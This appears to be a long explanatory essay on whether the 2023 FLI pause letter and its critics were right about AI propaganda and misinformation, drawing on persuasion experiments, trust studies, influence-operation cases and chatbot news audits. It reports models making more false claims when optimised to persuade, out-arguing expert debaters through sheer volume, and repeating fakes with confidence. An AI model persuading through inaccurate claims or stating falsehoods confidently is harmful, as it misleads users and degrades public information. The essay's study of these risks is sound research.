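A company that wants satisfied users may train its AI to maximise viewing time, and the AI may then lead some of them into conspiracy theories. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this example to show how hard it is to give a machine the right goal, a problem that could become catastrophic with a much stronger system. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the same practice mainly as a harm that companies do for profit. The two camps' accounts are compatible here, since a company can choose a bad target because it is profitable.

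### Concern about falsehood before the letter

People who study the risks of advanced AI worried about false content well before March 2023. In 2020 the Alan Turing Institute published a report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues on "epistemic security", the protection of a society's ability to make informed decisions. Weidinger's team drew on the report, as did Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. In 2021 Lin and colleagues found that larger models did worse on their test, TruthfulQA. OpenAI later used the test on GPT-4.

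In October 2021, 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy met to discuss how language models might change propaganda. Their discussions informed *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), published two months before the letter. The paper concludes that language models will probably change influence operations, that no single measure will solve the problem, and that remedies must deal with demand as well as supply. A pause in training can affect only the supply of propaganda, not the demand from readers who are eager to believe that their opponents are criminals.

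Worry about propaganda and untruth had already appeared in writing on existential risk, including works that FLI cited. This makes it less likely that FLI added the propaganda question merely to please people who cared about present harms.

That literature had also begun to consider how a catastrophe might build up from smaller harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite "Governing Boring Apocalypses", a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, as part of a shift in focus from single dramatic events to many ordinary weaknesses that interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed a similar idea from safety engineering, where accident investigators increasingly look for several contributing factors, such as poor maintenance and pressure to hurry, instead of one root cause. After the letter, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar*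 (2023) that regulators should address short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them together. He was answering critics who thought talk of extinction hindered work on present problems.

### How far these works share the reply's view

These sources largely agree with the reply about how false content does harm. Weidinger and colleagues cited *Stochastic Parrots* and likewise warned that people may overestimate a system that seems human and use it unsafely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote about effects that others had already documented, and blamed the profit motive as firmly as the reply does. Even Hendrycks and Mazeika, who looked furthest ahead, started from disinformation as a risk that already existed.

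The sources agree with the reply about the mechanism, but not about everything it says about AI companies. The reply's first complaint was about exploited workers, but Weidinger and colleagues expressly left out the working conditions of the people who label training data. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defined existential risk in terms of humanity's long-term potential and accepted that even a tiny chance of losing it deserves a great deal of effort. The reply's authors reject that way of setting priorities.

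The risk-factor argument also undermines the reply's claim that existential risk is a distraction from present harms. If false content makes catastrophes more likely, a person who fears extinction has a reason to regulate social media and chatbots now. But she would give priority to falsehoods that could ruin the response to a crisis, such as a rumour that keeps people from taking a vaccine. She would give little weight to a chatbot's slur against an immigrant family unless it also affected how people behave in an emergency, whereas Gebru and her co-authors consider that slur a serious harm in itself.

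## Experiments on persuasion, trust and attention

The letter's proposed pause on larger models would reduce propaganda only if larger models are more persuasive. The reply depends on two other assumptions, that people who see a mind in a chatbot trust it too much and that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. Researchers have since tested all three assumptions, in some cases on tens of thousands of people.

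### Does a larger model persuade better?

Experiments from before the letter mostly compared machine-written text with human text and found little difference on average, but they didn't show what would happen as models grew. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The gains from size shrank so sharply that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as big. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and once a model does both reliably, it has little more to gain.

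A chatbot can also answer objections, which a single message can't. In their next study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant on one of 707 issues, then compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later.

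Larger models did persuade better. The team measured size by the computation that went into a model's first stage of training. If a small model took $C_1$ and a large one $C_2$, the large one moved people further by about

$$\Delta = 1.59 \times \log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

points on the 100-point scale. Ten times the computation thus added 1.59 points (the 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.13), and doubling it added about half a point. The slope was slightly steeper, at 1.83, among open models to which the researchers gave identical later training. Among commercial models, which companies finish in different and secret ways, they found no reliable trend.

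The later training mattered more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. By the formula, a hundredfold increase in computation would add about 3.2 points. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which had probably taken more than five times as much computation.

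The researchers then trained a program to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of the August version of GPT-4o. By the study's estimates, training that Llama model took about a twenty-eighth of the computation used for GPT-4, so a limit based on computation, as FLI suggested, would not have applied to it. But the program that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so this doesn't show that a propagandist could get the same result with small models alone.

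Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had both considered messages tailored to a particular target. Giving the models information about each participant added less than half a point on average.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Giving people plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It shifted their views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to moral values worked less well. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points on average.

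Those claims were less often true when the models were set up to be most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when they told it to rely on information and 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation and get 30% of them wrong, while the average chatbot made fewer than 6 and got 16% wrong. That comes to six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

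False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy falls because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones. This supports FLI's phrase "propaganda and untruth" better than the letter did, since a campaigner who asks a model only for persuasion may get false claims as well.

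Larger models were more accurate when the later training was the same. But in one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5. So a pause on larger models would have had no predictable effect on accuracy either.

### Machines against expert persuaders

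In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and another team released a study, since revised and retitled, that compared AI with people who had a record of persuading others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The table shows how far their political attitudes shifted, compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

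| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, partly spent studying the AI | 9.7 |
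| AI | Instructions to give information | About 12.9 |

The AI's advantage came from the volume of its writing, which fits FLI's word "flood" quite well even within a single conversation. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

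The participants couldn't tell when they were being given false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This supports the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" that readers can't judge a text's accuracy from its coherence, although the paper was concerned more with a chatbot's accidental errors than with its attempts to persuade.

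In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared. Campaigners who wanted lasting results would probably have to keep talking to people.

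He would also have to get voters to talk to the chatbot. The researchers paid people to take part, and the political conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long arguing with a stranger's chatbot. Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. None of these experiments tested the false majority that worried DeepMind's researchers, in which one person poses as many.

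FLI and the reply to its letter both called for labels on machine-made content. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A label could still expose a fake crowd, because the deception there is about how many people are speaking.

FLI was right that a more powerful model is more persuasive, if "powerful" means larger. But size has only a small effect, and a pause on building larger models would leave developers free to train existing ones to persuade, which has a bigger effect. On this point the evidence favours the reply, which called for regulating what companies do with their systems. The 2026 study doesn't change that, because its main analysis compares AI with people, not large models with small ones.

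### Does seeing a mind make people trust a chatbot?

According to the reply, hyped language about AI leads people to imagine a mind behind the system, then to trust it, and then to believe falsehoods. If any of these steps did not hold, that would weaken the case against the letter's language.

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish the capacity to feel from the capacity to think and plan. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), stresses that crediting a system with competence doesn't mean crediting it with experience. Someone can think that a chatbot is clever and also that it feels nothing. The reply discusses sentience, but FLI's phrase "human-competitive intelligence" is about competence.

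Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults how conscious ChatGPT was, and how capable it was of ten kinds of thinking, such as planning, and ten kinds of feeling, such as guilt. They compared these ratings with how the same people responded to advice. Participants answered 40 questions of the form "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it.

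When ChatGPT's advice contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious were no more likely to switch, and perhaps slightly less. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who credited ChatGPT with more feeling also took its advice slightly less often. Belief in its intelligence was strongly associated with taking its advice more often. People who rated its intelligence ten points higher (out of 100) switched roughly three percentage points more often.

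People who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, but they didn't act on that trust. The researchers would have reached a different answer if they had only asked people how much they trusted ChatGPT. Earlier work on humanlike machines had found the same gap between what people say about trust and what they do.

This study can't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent causes people to trust it. People who have often seen it get things right may both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice. Following the advice was also reasonable, since the real ChatGPT would probably have known most of the populations. The questions were also dry. Someone asking whether to leave her husband may care much more about whether her adviser can feel, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the results could differ for such questions.

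Other experimenters varied what people see or read, which is closer to testing the effects of hype. In older studies that Colombatto and colleagues review, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, even though these had nothing to do with how well it drove. But a voice might make a car seem cleverer or more alive, so those studies can't show which belief increased trust.

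Experiments that change only how a language model is described have had mixed results. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described a language model in either humanlike or computational terms. The wording made no difference to how much thinking or feeling they saw in it. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, but below them for feeling. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports an experiment with 470 people in which videos did change such beliefs, and those that presented the models as companions had a different effect from those that presented them as machines or tools. FLI's letter calls AI systems minds, but it doesn't present them as companions.

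The most direct test of the reply's claim is *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the reply. The researchers showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products. A program might be described in humanlike terms as understanding a patient's symptoms, or more plainly as matching them against a database. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of the kind of product and the kind of human quality in the description. The team concluded that humanlike language may affect different groups differently.

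The last part of the chain, from too much trust to false belief, has better support. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on using chatbots to search for information, people with more trust in chatbots got fewer answers right when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, though trust helped them when it was right. Colombatto's participants didn't learn to be careful, taking the advice as often in the second half of the task as in the first, even though more than a third of it was wrong.

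These results support the reply's general warning that people who overestimate a chatbot will believe its errors, but they don't support its explanation. Believing that a chatbot is sentient doesn't appear to make people follow its factual advice, though believing that it is competent may well do so. That makes "human-competitive intelligence" a more worrying phrase than "powerful digital minds". But the concern also depends on such phrases raising readers' trust, and the experiment that came closest to testing this found no overall effect.

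### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis", citing Bender and Hanna's *Scientific American* article as a source of it. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain, to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, another read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

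Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The immediate harms included misinformation, bias and job losses. In the final and largest experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

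The headlines about existential risk raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points.

One result from the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. They measured impact again in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, and found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be due to chance. Their figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on that measure unlikely.

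Ratings are a weak test of distraction, though, because respondents can rate every risk highly, as in the surveys of AI researchers. Participants in two of the experiments also had to rank the risks against one another, but the published article focuses on the ratings. It also covers only the minutes after people read five headlines, whereas the public read about extinction for months after the letter. In a University of Zurich statement, Emma Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

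Other surveys suggest that extinction concerns the public less than other AI risks do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports a US survey that asked people about eight specific worries about AI. They were most concerned that someone would use realistic fake photos and audio to manipulate an election, and almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about it.

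### Attention outside a survey

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell complained in their reply that hype had overshadowed the recommendations they agreed with. Their complaint was not only about public worry, but also applies to newspaper front pages, research budgets and parliamentary timetables, which are limited in a way that concern isn't. A voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but if a committee has time for only six hearings, each one it spends on extinction leaves one fewer for deepfakes. Freire and colleagues note that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the choice of topics for public debate. They also cite Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view.

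Philosophers have also begun to examine the charge. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, names Timnit Gebru among the critics of talk about existential risk. It sets out the "Distraction Argument" step by step because academics had given such objections little rigorous treatment.

Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who complained in 2023 that people were using long-term concerns to divert attention from present harms, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's article and wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the article, reproduces his remarks. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason.

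Narayanan distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measure, from the work of groups that lobby for policy, but he didn't think distraction had happened among those groups either. He pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early case in which AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. The post's author thinks AI safety is now the side being harmed, because hostility to AI ethics has turned American officials against the word "safety". Neither of them offers data to support these views.

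The evidence on public concern goes against the reply. Its charge about press coverage, money and lawmakers' time needs a different test, such as counting articles, grants and hearings before and after the letter. The results would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had made every kind of worry about AI more prominent a few months earlier.

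## AI-made falsehood observed in use since 2023

In experiments on persuasion and trust, researchers pay people to read a text or talk to a chatbot, so the results can't measure how often people encounter AI-made falsehood in ordinary life. Some critics of FLI's letter predicted in 2023 that most people would rarely encounter it. They disagreed with FLI about misinformation itself, and their predictions are specific enough to check against what researchers have observed since.

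### Why some critics doubted the flood

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered the letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, on 29 March 2023, two days before DAIR published the reply. Their post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, begins with the propaganda question. They agreed that misinformation was one of AI's main risks but thought FLI had picked the speculative version of it. "Distributing disinformation is the hard part," they wrote, and a language model only makes the writing easier. People could already download models that could write disinformation, and the two had not seen any prominent campaign use them.

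Kapoor and Narayanan expected more harm from careless use of AI than from deliberate deception, because people tend to rely too much on automated systems, a habit known as automation bias. Their example was CNET, a technology news site, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. CNET had not intended to mislead its readers. Kapoor and Narayanan's concern is close to the reply's complaint about uncritical trust, and they recommended both "Stochastic Parrots" and Bender's thread to their readers.

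Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, gave a fuller explanation of why distribution is hard. Their argument is easier to follow as a product of three numbers. If $N$ is the number of false items in circulation, $r$ the average number of people who see each one, and $b$ the share of those people who believe it, then the number of times somebody comes to believe a falsehood is

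$$M = N \times r \times b.$$

Language models can easily raise $N$. But Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that $N \times r$, the total attention people give to falsehood, would hardly change because it depends on demand. Misinformation was already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of it, and they already had plenty available. If a site doubles its output while its readers have no more time, each article gets half as many readers and $M$ stays the same.

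They didn't expect $b$ to rise much either. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see the better fakes. AI can also improve honest journalism. Reliable content so outnumbers misleading content that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. They doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would help, and later experiments largely supported this. They set the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then misinform them aside as speculative, although conversation has since proved much more persuasive than a written message.

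They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies. They also left accidental errors out of their argument, because these depend too much on the particular tool and how people use it. But they said they saw no clear way for such errors to spread and put society at significant risk when users mean well. The prediction that overreliance is the likelier harm is Kapoor and Narayanan's, not theirs.

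FLI's question implies that machines will harm the public with propaganda and untruth on a large scale unless someone intervenes. The reply described synthetic media as already doing damage, partly because people trusted it too much. The sceptics expected more falsehood to circulate but thought readers would see little more of it.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared a real campaign before and after it adopted a language model. They downloaded a nearly complete record of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with made-up journalists. The site belonged to a Russian influence operation, a covert, coordinated campaign to sway opinion.

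Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From 20 September the wording was original, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched stories on Fox News and Russian state media. One article from that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained traces of the operators' instructions, such as to take a cynical tone about NATO or to favour Republicans. The operators also used a model to score stories for importance, presumably to help them choose which ones to rewrite.

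The team analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues then ran a survey experiment on 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with each article's main claim, by about the same amount, and readers found the website equally credible. The model may not account for all of the increase in output, because something else, such as the number of staff, may also have changed when the operators adopted AI.

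Most of these articles were propaganda in the neutral sense, slanted accounts of real events. The site also carried more than a dozen entirely invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted and don't attribute them to a language model. They think the other articles served mainly as a backdrop. A reader who followed a link to the yacht story would see a site that looked like a working newspaper, with fresh reports on crime and foreign affairs.

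The case fits FLI's forecast because AI greatly increased a propaganda site's output without making it less persuasive. But it also fits the sceptics' account of distribution, because the falsehood that spread furthest did so when people with large followings shared it. The operators also hadn't been short of text before using AI. They averaged about 94 articles a day over the eight months, and for most of that time they copied them.

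Fake news sites once took more work to run. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the agency's output included comments and memes, and outsiders don't know how many people ran DC Weekly.

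A six-month pause that began on the date of FLI's letter would have ended two days after DC Weekly's operators switched to AI. If the note about GPT-3 was right, the pause wouldn't have hindered them anyway, because that model was older and weaker than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that containment would fail because a model in GPT-3's class could already run on a 2020 laptop.

### Other campaigns

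AI companies publish reports on campaigns they catch using their products. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes one that OpenAI named "Sneer Review". Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had drawn a widespread backlash.

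This is the false majority that DeepMind's researchers had feared. It is disinformation even if every criticism of the game was fair, because the crowd of critics was invented. It is the kind of falsehood FLI warned about. Its scale is harder to judge, because OpenAI can see what people generate with ChatGPT but can't easily see how many others read it on another company's website.

The operators of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, email hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers with examples of their own fakes and ask them to investigate whether the material is real, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. They probably want publicity, since an article that debunks a fake also shows it to people who would otherwise have missed it. They would not need to do this if they could reach a large audience through volume alone, so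 the case supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Bluesky suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while researchers complained that X had done very little.

Some political uses of AI involve no deceit. For *Generative Propaganda* (not the DC Weekly study), researchers interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make political content with AI. They found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. A cartoonish video of a politician dancing may help or hurt him without misleading anyone about whether he danced. FLI's phrase covers this kind of propaganda without untruth, but neither group of sceptics discussed it much.

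All these cases come from campaigns that someone noticed. Careful operators who run a free model on their own computers won't appear in any AI company's report, and DC Weekly's operators exposed themselves partly by publishing their model's notes. Detection may also be getting worse. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. In the same article, an investigator at the disinformation-detection company Alethea said that generative AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such operations. The known cases are therefore a minimum. They can show that a practice exists, but an increase in their number could reflect either more campaigns or better detection.

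### Elections since 2024

Elections are the most obvious test of FLI's worry about democracy. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on AI in the many elections of 2024 and concluded that the large effects some people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In a shorter article, *Generative AI and elections*, they again called the concerns "overblown" on the available evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan had reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 article, "We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem."

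Everyone in this group had predicted in 2023 that AI-made disinformation would matter less than people feared, so they were judging their own predictions. Their conclusion is still plausible, because voters also learn about an election from parties, broadcasters, friends and years of experience, and a fake video has to compete with all of them. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports that when the UK media regulator Ofcom asked 5,550 people where they had found information about the May 2026 elections in Scotland, Wales and England, they most often named party communications and broadcast news.

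Reviews of this kind can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. If AI-made propaganda moved one voter in 500, nobody could separate that shift from the effects of an ordinary scandal, though it could decide a very close contest. The 2024 elections also came before the models that beat champion debaters in the 2026 persuasion experiment. The elections support the sceptics up to that point, and "Yet" in Simon and Altay's title is a sensible qualification.

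### How much of the web machines write

Three studies have measured how much web text AI produces. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that companies also use to train language models. The snapshots include both old and new pages.

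| Study | What the team counted | Date | Share that a machine wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites in English | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | More than a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |

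Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the machine-made share for pages of any age is more than twice Pew Research Center's. New pages contain more machine-made text than old ones, but that doesn't explain the gap. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also used another detector on English pages, corrected for both false alarms and missed text, and left out very short pages. These choices may account for part of the gap. Pew's figure for newer pages is also limited because Pew found publication dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages aren't a random selection.

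Even the lowest estimate is an enormous amount of text, and the growth is speeding up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both "flood" and the reply's "explosion of synthetic media" are fair descriptions of this growth.

Much of this text is on pages that probably have few visitors. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which measures how many other sites link to a site and how well connected those sites are. Pages with few links to them usually have small audiences, though PageRank doesn't measure visits directly. Machine-made text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's website, and on 27.5% in the least central group, mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least central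 groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. Pew found signs of AI on only about 1% of government and university pages.

None of these figures measures propaganda or untruth. If a restaurant owner asks a chatbot to describe his menu, the page counts as machine-made even if the description is accurate.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether machine-made text was making the web less accurate. They had a language model pick out up to five factual claims from each page, then paid 50 people to look for evidence and judge each claim. They compared the share of claims that the evidence contradicted each month with that month's share of machine-made text. If AI were making the web less accurate, the two should have risen together, but the correlation was −0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even so, most of the roughly 300 Americans the team surveyed thought they were encountering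 more false information online as AI content spread.

The test was too small to settle the matter. Each of the 50 checkers assessed claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles over 33 months. That is fewer than eight articles a month, or fewer than 40 claims at five claims an article. If one claim in ten were false, the share found false in a given month could range from almost nothing to about 20% by chance alone, so a moderate loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. The team also compared months rather than comparing machine-made pages with human ones, and didn't count a claim as false when the checkers found too little evidence either way.

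Dolezal and colleagues found clearer differences in variety and tone. The machine-made websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other websites, and their score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. These changes come closest to the warning in DeepMind's catalogue that models repeat common views and lose rare ones, and are neither propaganda nor untruth. The reply's writers share that worry, but they had bigotry in mind, which is much more serious than uniform, cheerful text.

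### What chatbots tell people about the news

A chatbot gives a false answer directly to the person who asked the question, so every such answer has at least one reader without needing to be distributed. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about limited attention therefore gives little reassurance about errors of this kind.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large international audit of such answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions about the news. They assessed 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, and included citing no source or one that didn't support the answer. Significant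 accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% left out important context.

The 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem, not the share that were false. Google's Gemini raised this figure, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. The judges had a stake in the result because chatbots compete with broadcasters for audiences. They had also told the chatbots to use reporting from the judges' own organisations where possible. But they published their method, and anyone can recognise many of the faults. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a comedian's joke as reporting.

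The chatbots did worst on fast-moving and disputed stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This is consistent with the idea that models err most where reliable text is scarce, as it is in the first days after a disaster. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%.

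Newer models have replaced the ones in that audit, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has run two more recent tests. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes the later one, in which researchers put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation. Their errors were mostly outdated facts and arithmetic mistakes. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini calculated how many people had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from the total to 1 August, but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August itself.

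Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that chatbots give right and wrong answers in the same confident tone. The figure of 12,210 arrivals looks as exact as any official figure, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, points out that chatbots can also get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so make conspiracy theories seem more respectable. A count of wrong facts would miss this fault.

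These falsehoods are unintentional, and they fit Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast best. They also fit the reply, which called for companies to be accountable for their products' output. FLI's word "untruth" covers them too.

### When chatbots repeat propaganda

Full Fact's earlier test, which began in February 2026, examined how chatbots handle falsehoods already in circulation. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok and one Gemini model identified a fake picture as a real photograph connected with an Iranian children's funeral. Grok also described a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Some chatbots gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article, but others continued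 to give wrong ones.

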